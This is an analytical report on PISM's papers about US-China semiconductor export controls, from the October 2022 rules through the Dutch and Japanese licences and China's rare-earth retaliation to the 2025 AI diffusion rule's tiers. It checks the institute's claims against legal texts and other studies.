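# The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) on US-China technology rivalry and semiconductor export controls

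## PISM, the chip supply chain and the US controls of October 2022

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, after its Polish name, Polski Instytut Spraw Międzynarodowych) is a state-funded foreign-policy institute in Warsaw. Since 2021 its analysts have written a series of short papers on the contest between the United States and China over semiconductors, the chips used in everything from cars to missiles, and over the artificial intelligence (AI) that depends on the most powerful chips. The US has relied largely on export controls, which forbid selling a product or technology abroad or allow it only with a government licence. In October 2022 it introduced its broadest chip controls up to that time. Poland, a member of the EU and NATO, buys its advanced chips from other countries.

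### The institute

Polish lawmakers set up PISM in 1947, repealed its founding act in 1961 and revived the institute with a new act in 1996. It is a separate legal person, not a department of the foreign ministry. Under the current law, Kancelaria Sejmu's *Ustawa z dnia 20 grudnia 1996 r. o Polskim Instytucie Spraw Międzynarodowych* (1996), the prime minister appoints the director for five years after consulting the foreign minister. The foreign minister runs the competition for that post, names the members of the institute's council and supervises the institute. The article on supervision covers PISM's compliance with the law and its statutes, and does not mention approval of what its analysts publish.

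The money is mostly public. Wantoch-Rekowski, in *The Polish Institute of International Affairs*, went through the financial plans attached to Poland's budget acts and found that the state subsidy made up 91% of planned revenue in 2021 and 93% in 2023, when it came to 18.8 million zlotys out of 20.3 million. He concludes that PISM can function only because of the subsidy. (He also doubts that it needs to exist as a separate body, since the ministry could do the same work.)

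PISM also has an office in Washington, which has registered with the US Justice Department as the agent of a foreign principal. The office's filing for the six months to July 2025, the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Supplemental Statement* (2025), reports contacts with policy circles and academics, and lobbying of Congress and the executive branch. This is ordinary work for a state institute abroad, but it means PISM takes some part in the policy debates its analysts describe. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile of the institute, *The Polish Institute of International Affairs*, describes PISM as independent but also says, in the same sentence, that its mission is to promote Polish foreign policy.

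Three PISM formats are relevant here: the Bulletin, a short analysis, usually two pages long; the Spotlight, a brief question-and-answer comment on a recent event; and the Policy Paper, a longer study with recommendations. PISM's *Bulletin, 2025* (2025), a page of its digital library, describes the Bulletin as analytical papers by the institute's research staff. It is unclear whether a Bulletin represents PISM's position, because each one lists its author and editors but includes no statement either way. Another Warsaw institute, the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), prints a disclaimer. The issue containing Uznańska's *Przerwane oblężenie* (2024), a commentary on China's processor industry, states that authors' opinions are not the official position of the Polish authorities. It is sensible to credit each judgement in a PISM paper to the analyst who signed it, while remembering that the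 institute's editors approved it.

### Who makes a chip, and who can stop it

The Nvidia H100 is a processor that companies buy by the thousand to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs it but owns no factory. Its engineers lay out the circuit with specialised, mostly American software and send the design to TSMC, a contract manufacturer (a foundry) in Taiwan. TSMC builds the circuit in layers on a disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away along the pattern or deposit new material. After hundreds of such steps, the manufacturer cuts the disc into chips, tests them and packages them.

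Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a process node and name it in nanometres (nm). The number once matched a real dimension on the chip. It is now closer to a brand name, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and more computing for the same electricity. The node a manufacturer can reach depends largely on its lithography machines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind, and the most advanced of them use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can draw much finer lines in one pass. A manufacturer with only DUV machines can get to about 7 nm by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells EUV machines; it shares the DUV market with Nikon and Canon of Japan.

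Nobody can replace a link in this chain quickly. Oskar Szydłowski (2021) wrote in *A Technological Arms Race*, a Bulletin of 16 July, that a leading factory costs $15–20 billion, takes several years to build, must sell hundreds of millions of units a year to break even, and needs tens of millions of litres of treated water a day.

PISM's papers give different market shares, apparently because they measure different things. Szydłowski wrote that Taiwanese and South Korean firms held 83% of the market, TSMC alone 54%, with American and Chinese firms at a few percent each. Sixteen months later Andrzej Dąbrowski (2022), in *Microchips and Semiconductors*, gave Taiwan 20% of world production, South Korea 19%, Japan 17%, China 16% and American companies 13%. Neither author explains what he is counting. Szydłowski's figures fit the foundry business, where firms make chips to other firms' designs.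 Dąbrowski's fit all chip production, including the cheap chips in washing machines and payment cards. The foundry figure has changed the most, and by 2025 the market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share at about 70%.

A country's power to block others depends on its control of single steps in the chip supply chain, so national totals are a poor guide to it. Dąbrowski writes that Taiwan made 92% of what he calls modern 10 nm chips (the statistic usually refers to chips below 10 nm). Szydłowski notes that every manufacturer, including those in China, uses equipment from American, European and Japanese companies, and that firms from the same countries supply most processor designs. Taiwan could therefore cut the world off from advanced chips, and the Netherlands, Japan and the US could each keep a newcomer from making them. China's leverage came from materials, since by Szydłowski's figures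 it produced more than half of the world's silicon and germanium.

### July 2021: a race that China was losing

Szydłowski, writing during the pandemic chip shortage, concluded that the US was winning and was already limiting China's ability to modernise. He dates the rivalry from 2017 and the American campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. He adds that in June 2021 President Biden banned American investment in 59 Chinese companies, including SMIC, China's largest foundry.

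Szydłowski's case rests on two estimates. He wrote that China met only about 30% of its own demand for chips, and that it would depend on foreign technology for more advanced chips for at least a decade, because developing 3 nm production would probably take that long. The first estimate was, if anything, too high. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China supplied about 16% of the Chinese market in 2020, and Chinese-owned firms only about 6%. He gives no derivation for the second, and 3 nm was an odd benchmark in 2021 because nobody was yet making such chips commercially. He wrote that only TSMC could make them, but TSMC did not begin volume production until the end of 2022. China was at 16/14 nm by his account. His forecast runs to 2031, so it can't be judged yet, though Chinese firms have since advanced below 14 nm faster than he implied.

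He also saw limits to American pressure. China was the main location for foreign manufacturers' factories, and American technology companies needed the Chinese market to grow. Those companies lobbied Washington, often successfully, and some got around the restrictions through joint ventures with Chinese partners. He called the results of American pressure on Taiwan "moderate". He thought Washington was unlikely to persuade Seoul to restrict chip sales because about 30% of South Korea's exports went to China.

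Washington could already restrict foreign chipmakers without persuading anyone, contrary to what that argument assumes. It had used a legal instrument to do so, chiefly against Huawei, and in October 2022 it extended that instrument to whole classes of chips.

### What the October 2022 rules did

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, published the rules on 7 October 2022. BIS summarised them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) and set out the legal text in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). An exporter whose product falls under a control must apply to BIS for a licence. The stated policy for most applications under these rules was a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can show why they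 should grant it.

BIS created a new entry on its control list, 3A090, for high-performance chips, and another for computers that contain them. A separate control covered items bound for Chinese supercomputers. A chip fell under 3A090 if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and it performs 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992. In response, Nvidia made a version for China with slower links. BIS reworked the controls a year later and announced the changes in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

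**Machines, software and know-how.** A further new entry, 3B090, covered certain advanced chip-making equipment, and as Poellot, Aiello LeBeau and Seymour, in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, explain, the same controls applied to the related software and technology. BIS also looked at the destination. Whatever the item, if it was subject to US export rules and was going to a factory in China that made chips beyond a set level, the seller needed a licence. The levels were:

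| Type of chip | A factory in China was covered if it made |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, with non-planar transistors |
| DRAM (working memory) | chips with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| NAND (flash storage) | chips with 128 layers or more |

Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced the presumption of denial, while BIS would decide case by case on factories owned by multinationals. The logic threshold exactly matches the level at which Szydłowski had placed China's manufacturers in 2021. BIS was therefore restricting production that Chinese firms were already capable of, which is much harsher than keeping them from the next generation. Sellers also needed a licence for items that would help China build its own chip-making equipment.

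From 12 October, "U.S. persons" needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at the covered factories. Dąbrowski describes this as a restriction on US citizens, but the legal term also includes permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. Earlier rules of this kind generally applied only if the person knew that the work served a forbidden purpose, such as a missile programme. BIS dropped that condition for advanced chips, arguing that China's fusion of civilian and military industry makes the end use too hard to establish. The restriction also applied to support involving foreign-made goods outside the reach of US export rules, so an American engineer could not service a foreign machine in a covered Chinese factory without a licence.

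Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so a control on shipments out of the United States would have missed them. BIS instead relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to items made abroad if they are the "direct product" of US technology, software or plant, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). For example, a foundry in Taiwan that uses American software and etching machines to make a processor above the 3A090 thresholds needs a US licence to ship it to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States. If the foundry ships without a licence, it risks losing access to American technology. BIS wrote two new rules of this type, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and widened an existing one for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of buyers that require special licences.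 A Chinese company that designs an advanced chip with American software also needs a US licence to send the design to a foundry outside China.

Neither of the new direct product rules covered chip-making machines. A Dutch or Japanese lithography machine with little American content therefore stayed largely outside the American rules, apart from the ban on US persons providing help.

Dąbrowski writes that Commerce "waived" some Korean, Japanese and Taiwanese companies with plants in China, so that they could keep importing for a time. Neither he nor the announcement names any of them. Commerce's texts provide two general forms of relief, a case-by-case review for plants whose owners are headquartered in the US or listed partner countries, and a temporary general licence for limited manufacturing in China of goods meant for use elsewhere. The licence ran until 7 April 2023, according to the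 law firm BakerHostetler's *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business with China*. But Dąbrowski seems to mean the one-year authorisations that BIS gave to individual companies. SK Hynix of South Korea announced one for its memory production in China and TSMC one for its plant in Nanjing, and press reports added Samsung, which makes flash memory in Xi'an. His mention of Japan is harder to match to any plant.

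### Dąbrowski's reading: one policy with two halves

Dąbrowski's Bulletin came out on 4 November 2022, four weeks after the controls. It is mainly about the CHIPS Act, the subsidy law Congress passed that summer. He treats the controls as the other half of the same policy, in which subsidies would bring production home and export licensing would hold China back. He calls the Act an important element of "decoupling", by which he means reducing the US economy's dependence on China.

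He gives the Act's size as about $200 billion, of which the government would spend $53.7 billion directly while the rest awaited further votes in Congress. He lists $39 billion in subsidies for factories over five years, $11 billion for research and training programmes, $6 billion in loans and guarantees, $2 billion for military research networks and $200 million for training workers, plus a 25% tax credit for companies that invest in American production. These sums add up to $58.2 billion, more than his total of $53.7 billion, because the $6 billion is a ceiling on loans within the $39 billion. Congress actually appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors. Most of the money that still needed votes was for general scientific research, so $200 billion badly overstates the support for chip production.

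Much of Dąbrowski's evidence for the Act concerns older kinds of chip, which the October controls hardly affected. American carmakers built 1.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than in 2019, and Ford was parking unfinished cars because it lacked 40–65 nm chips. Javelin and Stinger launchers, which the US was sending to Ukraine, need about 250 chips each. A Chinese factory that made only 28 nm chips fell outside the controls' thresholds. Dąbrowski writes that Washington wanted to hinder state-controlled Chinese firms from increasing chip production, which is a broader aim than the rules reflect. The official justification was narrower still, and concerned nuclear and missile design, military AI and surveillance. His further claim that the US aimed to prevent Chinese dominance of the global chip market is an inference about motive. It is plausible given where BIS set the logic threshold, but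 it does not appear in the legal text.

The CHIPS Act and the export controls overlap in one provision, which Dąbrowski mentions only briefly: companies that took CHIPS Act money could not invest in the capacity of their existing plants in China, with some exceptions for older chips. For TSMC and Samsung, which already ran factories in China and were planning others in the US, this added to the limits imposed by the export licences. Dąbrowski's analysis is strongest on the consequences for Asian manufacturers. He saw that the temporary permits only postponed the problem, and that companies from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had to expect shrinking capacity in their Chinese plants, financial losses and a weaker competitive position. The policy, he wrote, came at the expense of their economic interests. He expected the NATO countries to gain, since they too had relied on Asian suppliers for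 the chips in their weapons.

He made one firm forecast about China's response. Cut off from skilled staff and licensed technology, Chinese industry would have to pay for slow and expensive research, so Beijing was "likely to step up espionage efforts" to fill the gaps. He urged NATO to treat this as an urgent challenge. The logic is sound, but he cites no cases and no baseline, which makes the forecast nearly impossible to prove wrong. Szydłowski had made a more specific forecast, that Chinese firms would lure away TSMC's engineers with salaries many times higher, a mostly legal approach. Neither author considered that China might use its hold on germanium as a weapon, although Szydłowski had the production figure.

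Dąbrowski also does not mention the foreign direct product rule. In his Bulletin, he presents the controls as limits on American exports, without saying that they also applied to a foundry in Taiwan or that they left Dutch and Japanese machines mostly untouched. By April 2023, PISM had turned its attention to other governments. In *Budowa koalicji* ("Building a Coalition"), Damian Wnukowski (2023) examined how Washington was bringing in its partners, and presented the October licences as the culmination of American efforts to reduce China's supply of foreign chips and technology.

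## Dutch and Japanese licences and China's responses

In his Bulletin of 26 April 2023, Wnukowski argued that the US controls of October 2022 did not bind every foreign producer, and that those outside them might replace what China could no longer buy from the US. China had no advanced chip-making machines of its own, and very few firms anywhere sold them, so the controls' success would depend largely on whether those firms' home countries joined in. He took the export licences that the Netherlands and Japan had announced in March as a sign that they would, and wrote that US policy was "increasingly being accepted".

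He cites a 27% year-on-year fall in China's chip imports in January and February 2023 as evidence that the controls were already working. This is weak evidence, though he claims only that the controls "contributed" to the fall. The figure matches Chinese customs data on the number of chips imported, which count a part worth a few cents the same as an Nvidia A100, and the controls covered a tiny fraction of that number. Worldwide chip revenue was also about 20% lower in those months than a year earlier, because the pandemic shortage had turned into a glut.

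Wnukowski expected the controls to slow China's economy and military build-up, make an attack on Taiwan harder, and make it difficult for China to supply Russia with chips and other dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). The prediction about Russia is the least convincing, because Russian missiles and drones mostly use older, widely available chips, which fell outside both the American thresholds and the new licences on advanced machines. He wanted the US, the EU and their partners to coordinate chip research and export restrictions, for example through licences, mainly on products with military uses. This advice fits the problem better, because such licences could also cover older chips. The obstacles he saw were that goods might reach China through third countries and that countries such as Germany and South Korea depended heavily on trade with China.

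### What the licences cover

According to press reports that Wnukowski cites, the US persuaded both governments in January 2023, but nobody officially confirmed an agreement. Neither government named China. The Dutch government cited national security, and Japan said it wanted to keep its products out of military use. Japan's licences were to apply to all countries, but in practice it let exporters use simpler bulk licences for 42 friendly destinations, which did not include China.

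The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China in 2019. Wnukowski attributes this to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and dual-use exports to which China does not belong. The Arrangement only gives its members a common list of goods to control, and each government decides on its own licences. Joris Teer (2025) explains in *Tech War 2.0*, a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, that The Hague has withheld the licence ASML needs.

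The 2023 rules reached one level down, to the more advanced DUV machines, the kind that can still reach 7 nm. Japan's list of 23 types of machine also included equipment for cleaning, coating, etching and inspecting silicon discs. The rules have tightened several times since:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan's licences on 23 types of machine take effect |
| September 2023 | Dutch licences on the more advanced DUV machines take effect |
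| October 2023 | The US claims control over two older ASML models if they contain any American parts and are going to an advanced Chinese factory |
| January 2024 | The Hague partly revokes licences that ASML already held |
| September 2024 | The Hague takes over the licensing of those two older models |
| December 2024 | The US extends its foreign direct product rule to chip-making machines, but exempts the Netherlands and Japan |
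| April 2025 | Dutch licences extend to some measuring and inspection equipment |

Controls on servicing could do more damage than controls on sales. Teer notes that the Dutch measures can extend to maintenance and spare parts, which gives The Hague, and by extension Washington, the option of shutting down existing Chinese production, at least until Chinese engineers learn to run the machines without ASML. People in the European industry told him in mid-2025 that a vast expansion of US controls on ASML's exports looked "imminent", but Washington then turned to bargaining with Beijing instead. The allies' rules are still looser than the American ones. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists, among the bills before the Senate in November 2026, a proposal to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

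### How much the allies' delay cost

Uznańska's July 2024 study for OSW, published in English as *A siege broken?*, supports Wnukowski's premise that the allies held the decisive technology, but weakens the case for his optimism. The American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions together covered firms that supplied about 80% of the world's chip-making equipment, and fewer than 5% of the lithography systems in Chinese factories were Chinese-built. However, the Dutch government announced its licence requirement in March 2023, brought it into force only in September, and kept granting ASML permission to ship restricted DUV machines until the end of the year.

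Chinese firms used the time to stockpile. In September 2023 China's imports of Dutch lithography systems were 1,850% higher than a year before. China accounted for 46% of ASML's sales in the third quarter and 26.3% over the whole year. Wnukowski had treated the March announcements as the allies' decision to join and didn't consider how many machines China could buy before the licences took effect. He could have anticipated this, since Chinese companies had stockpiled before. After the first American measures against it, Huawei spent about $23.5 billion on chips, components and materials in 2019, 73% more than the previous year.

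OSW also found gaps in the American controls. State-supported computing centres that had hoarded Nvidia chips rented them to blacklisted companies. Other Chinese firms used foreign cloud services, set up shell companies or smuggled chips in shipments labelled as waste. Nvidia repeatedly redesigned its products to stay just within the rules. Uznańska concluded that US pressure had slowed China's progress without preventing it, and that the effects of the restrictions should become visible by 2029.

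### Micron, subsidies and the 40% target

China's first responses were to accuse the US of seeking "technological hegemony" and, according to Wnukowski, to open a security review in April 2023 of products from Micron, a large American maker of memory chips. He saw the review as retaliation and thought Beijing might use similar measures to make individual countries change their policies. In May the Chinese regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. The ban did China little harm, since Samsung and SK Hynix sell similar chips.

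China's longer-term response was to fund its chip industry. Wnukowski cites an estimate that Beijing spends about $30 billion a year on the industry, and gives the example of a $1.9 billion grant to the memory maker YMTC in March 2023. He also mentions a planned programme that might exceed $140 billion. Part of the spending goes through the Big Fund, a state investment fund. OSW put the fund's third round at $27 billion, a figure from press reports in March 2024, but the round had 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) when Beijing launched it that May.

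As Wnukowski says, the results up to then had been poor. By his figures, factories in China made 16% of the chips the country used in 2021, and Chinese companies made only 6%. Foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, account for the difference. Both shares had barely changed since 2020, for which the government's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, had set a target of 40%. Its target for 2025 was 70%. OSW puts the Chinese companies' share in 2021 at 7%. The two institutes probably rounded the same estimate differently, since IC Insights put the share at 6.6%.

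The controls also led Chinese firms to invest in older chips, which were not restricted. According to OSW, China had 27% of world capacity for chips of 20–45 nm, and its share could reach about 40% within three to five years. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, estimates China's share of all chip fabrication capacity at around 30%. Wnukowski had expected China to concentrate more on its own production, but he wrote about this as a race for advanced chips, whereas the growth in older chips matters more to European carmakers.

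### 7 nm chips and DeepSeek

Four months after Wnukowski's Bulletin, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. SMIC had no EUV machines and probably relied on repeated DUV exposure. OSW cites an estimate that only 15% of the chips made this way worked, which would make each usable chip more than six times as expensive as it would be with no defects. The estimate dates from August 2022, a year before the phone's release, so SMIC's yield may well have improved by the time the phone went on sale. A state-funded company can bear such costs for a long time, but it still needs far more machine time per usable chip, and the Dutch licences limit the number of machines.

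The second shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Aleksandra Wójtowicz wrote in *Trump's Policies Seek to Speed Up, Protect AI Development in the U.S.* (PISM Bulletin, 7 April 2025) that DeepSeek cast doubt on the effectiveness of the controls. Many people in Washington were saying the same. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that Biden's policies had constrained American companies without effectively restricting China, according to National Law Review's *US AI export controls and strategic shifts under Trump administration*.

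DeepSeek damages the case for controls less than it first appeared to. The company trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, chips with slower interconnects that Nvidia made for China to comply with the October 2022 rules. Washington banned exports of the H800 to China a year later. DeepSeek therefore showed that the first thresholds were badly drawn, not that a Chinese company can do without American chips. Its founder had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. Wójtowicz's doubt is still valid against the stronger claim, sometimes made for the controls, that they would keep Chinese models far behind. More efficient training lets a company do more with a limited stock of chips, although American companies with larger stocks can copy the methods.

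Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, equivalent to less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. China has not reduced its dependence on foreign firms for advanced lithography. It has made progress in high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, and the Chinese start-up Zhipu has trained a model on domestic chips. But ByteDance and Alibaba still train models on American chips in data centres outside China.

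Machines were still the bottleneck three years after the Dutch and Japanese licences took effect, which is fairly strong support for Wnukowski's central claim. His military argument is only partly supported. Bresnick notes that China's armed forces want advanced American chips to analyse battlefield data and run large models, but that many uses, such as recognising targets in images, don't require them.

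### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China also had a bottleneck it could exploit, which Wnukowski overlooked. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. According to Teer, China produces 98% of the world's gallium and 94% of its germanium. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China extended licensing to several rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. Jay Ganglani (2026) recounts in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the US and Europe.

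On 9 October 2025 China went much further, with rules closely modelled on the American ones. They applied to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the US foreign direct product rule applies to chips made in Taiwan. According to Defence Industry Europe's *A blow dealt to Europe's defence*, Beijing would generally refuse licences where the final buyer was a defence company and decide case by case on materials for chips at 14 nm and below. Chinese citizens would need permission to work on foreign rare-earth projects, much like the American restriction on "U.S. persons" working in Chinese chip factories.

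Trump threatened 100% tariffs, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. PISM's China analyst Marcin Przychodniak set out the terms in the Spotlight *No breakthrough in US-China relations after Xi-Trump talks* (2025), which wrongly dates the meeting to 29 October. The US halved a fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10%. It also suspended a rule covering firms at least half-owned by companies on US blacklists, though Przychodniak describes the rule as covering foreign firms with majority-Chinese ownership. China promised to buy more American farm products and suspended its October rare-earth rules for one year, but the April licences remained in force.

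Przychodniak judged that the deal resolved none of the underlying disputes and only gave the US time to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths and China time to reduce its dependence on American chips. He thought that the US had made most of the concrete concessions and that Beijing would see this as proof that its policy worked. OSW's analysts reached nearly the same view in *The Trump–Xi meeting. A fragile truce on unclear conditions*, but they noticed a discrepancy between the two governments' accounts that he had missed. The White House said that China had agreed to the "de facto removal" of the mineral controls it had imposed since 2023 and to general licences for American users, while Beijing announced only the one-year suspension. OSW warned that this disagreement could restart the conflict.

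The larger change was in the purpose of export controls. Earlier administrations had described them as a matter of national security and therefore not negotiable. Teer argues that Washington began to trade them away once shortages of Chinese supplies hit American factories. This is awkward for the Netherlands, which had restricted ASML's sales to China on security grounds at American urging before the US cleared the way for Nvidia to sell powerful chips there. Wnukowski's coalition depended on the allies believing that Washington would maintain its own controls.

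The truce also gave Europe little protection from Chinese retaliation over other disputes. Paulina Uznańska's *China hits Europe's defence industry* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 China added 14 EU organisations to its export control list in response to EU sanctions on Russia. Two of them, Wrocław University of Science and Technology and the sensor maker Vigo Photonics, were Polish. They were the first Polish targets of such measures, according to CHOICE's *Beijing's First Polish Restrictions and Why Poland Will Not Change Its Approach*.

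### Nvidia's chips as a concession

The United States reversed its policy on chip sales to China several times in 20 months. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia disclosed the new licence requirement that month, although Teer dates the halt to February. That summer Washington let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump offered China the much more powerful H200, with a 25% fee for the government.

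The US gave its H200 policy legal force in January 2026 and began to review applications individually. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* reports that buyers must show adequate security procedures and that a third party must test the chips in the United States before export. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they incur a 25% import tariff when they enter the US for testing. The US probably requires this route because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

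Supporters of the sales, including the administration, argue that the earlier bans gave the Chinese market to domestic competitors and that American chips should stay at the centre of AI worldwide. Bresnick replies that China would use the imports while building its own industry. He argues that China expects Washington to cut off supplies again eventually, so a pause in the controls gives it no reason to stop subsidising domestic production. He cites a recent order requiring Chinese data centres to obtain more than half of their chips from domestic producers.

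Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. In PISM's Bulletin *Donald Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Przychodniak notes that the leaders signed no economic agreements. The US side said that China had promised to resolve the rare-earth problem, but the Chinese statement did not mention this. Przychodniak also cites unofficial reports that the US would approve a limited number of H200s, but says the Chinese authorities had little interest in them and preferred to develop their own technology. He concludes, as he did in October, that both sides were using the calm to reduce their dependence on each other before the next round of the dispute.

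He was mostly right about the authorities, but Chinese companies wanted the chips. Washington approved 10 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Lucy Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (Luke James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

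According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Several internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. This supports Bresnick's view that American sales do not distract China from self-sufficiency. It is harder to reconcile with his claim that chip shortages are the greatest threat to China's AI ambitions, unless Beijing is willing to accept slower progress now or expects its companies to keep using chips abroad.

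On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Its chief executive Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The Megaspeed case is an example of the third-country problem that Wnukowski raised in 2023, but a Chinese company can now also use a chip in Malaysia without importing it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November addresses both imports and remote use. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. It also requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing to companies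 headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US government's measure of computing power. This is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, a small cluster by current standards.

The rule came into force on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing has promised to retaliate against such curbs, and its rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). In September, the two governments extended the truce until 10 January 2027. Analysts expect another extension when the leaders meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

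## The AI diffusion rule and Poland's place in the second tier

The November 2026 rule was Washington's second attempt to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. The first, which was much broader, was the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. It would have capped the number of advanced AI chips that most of the world could buy. The cap would have applied to Poland but not to Germany or France.

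In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a PISM Spotlight of 17 January (the PDF misprints the year as 2024), Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) judged that the rule would hardly affect Poland at first but could later keep Polish companies from building leading AI models. They date the announcement to 15 January, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) announced it in a press release on 13 January. Their chip figures match the legal text, the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but they misstate one provision and leave out others that affect their conclusions.

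### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any country. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule so that the requirement also covered chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It then eased the requirement more for some countries than for others.

Tier I consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Ten were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company headquartered in one of these countries could import chips there without a licence after signing a certificate promising not to pass them on.

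According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Tier III consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. PISM writes that the rule banned these countries from importing advanced chips. In fact, BIS left its existing controls on them unchanged, including the presumption of denial. Nvidia's H20 fell below the threshold and did not count towards any country's cap, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

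All other countries were in Tier II, from Switzerland and Israel to Yemen. This group included 17 EU members: the 13 that had joined since 2004, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. BIS would normally approve licences for a Tier II country until the country reached its cap, and refuse them after that.

PISM correctly says that Washington wanted the rule to stop China from buying chips through other countries or renting them in foreign data centres, and to keep American technology at the centre of AI development. BIS justified the worldwide licence requirement by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

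The controls on renting out chips were narrower than PISM suggests. A Tier I buyer had to promise not to rent its chips to companies from outside Tier I for training the most powerful closed models. BIS defined these as models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations whose developers do not publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Renting out chips to train smaller models or run finished ones was largely unrestricted. The November 2026 rule goes further because it applies however the customer uses the chips.

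BIS also restricted exports of the weights themselves, which the Spotlight doesn't mention. An American company could keep the weights of a leading closed model in Poland only in a secure facility run by a Tier I company. Polish customers could still use the model over the internet.

### From TPP to chips

BIS wrote the caps in TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832. Dividing the caps by that number gives PISM's figures:

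| Limit | TPP in the rule | H100s | PISM's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier II country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | around 50,000 |
| The same, after security assurances to the US | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | around 100,000 |
| Small buyer, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | up to 1,700 |
| Certified company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 | around 320,000 |

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a study by a Washington think tank, arrives at nearly identical numbers.

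PISM's Spotlight doesn't say that the allowance of 1,700 chips for small buyers was annual. One Polish university could have bought about 5,100 H100s over three years without using any of the national cap. Its figure of 320,000 was the final limit in a schedule that started at 40,000 in early 2025 and rose to 100,000 at the end of that year and 270,000 at the end of 2026. The limit applied to each certified company separately, in each country where it held a certificate. To be certified, a company had to meet strict security standards and remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, and its government needed an arrangement with Washington.

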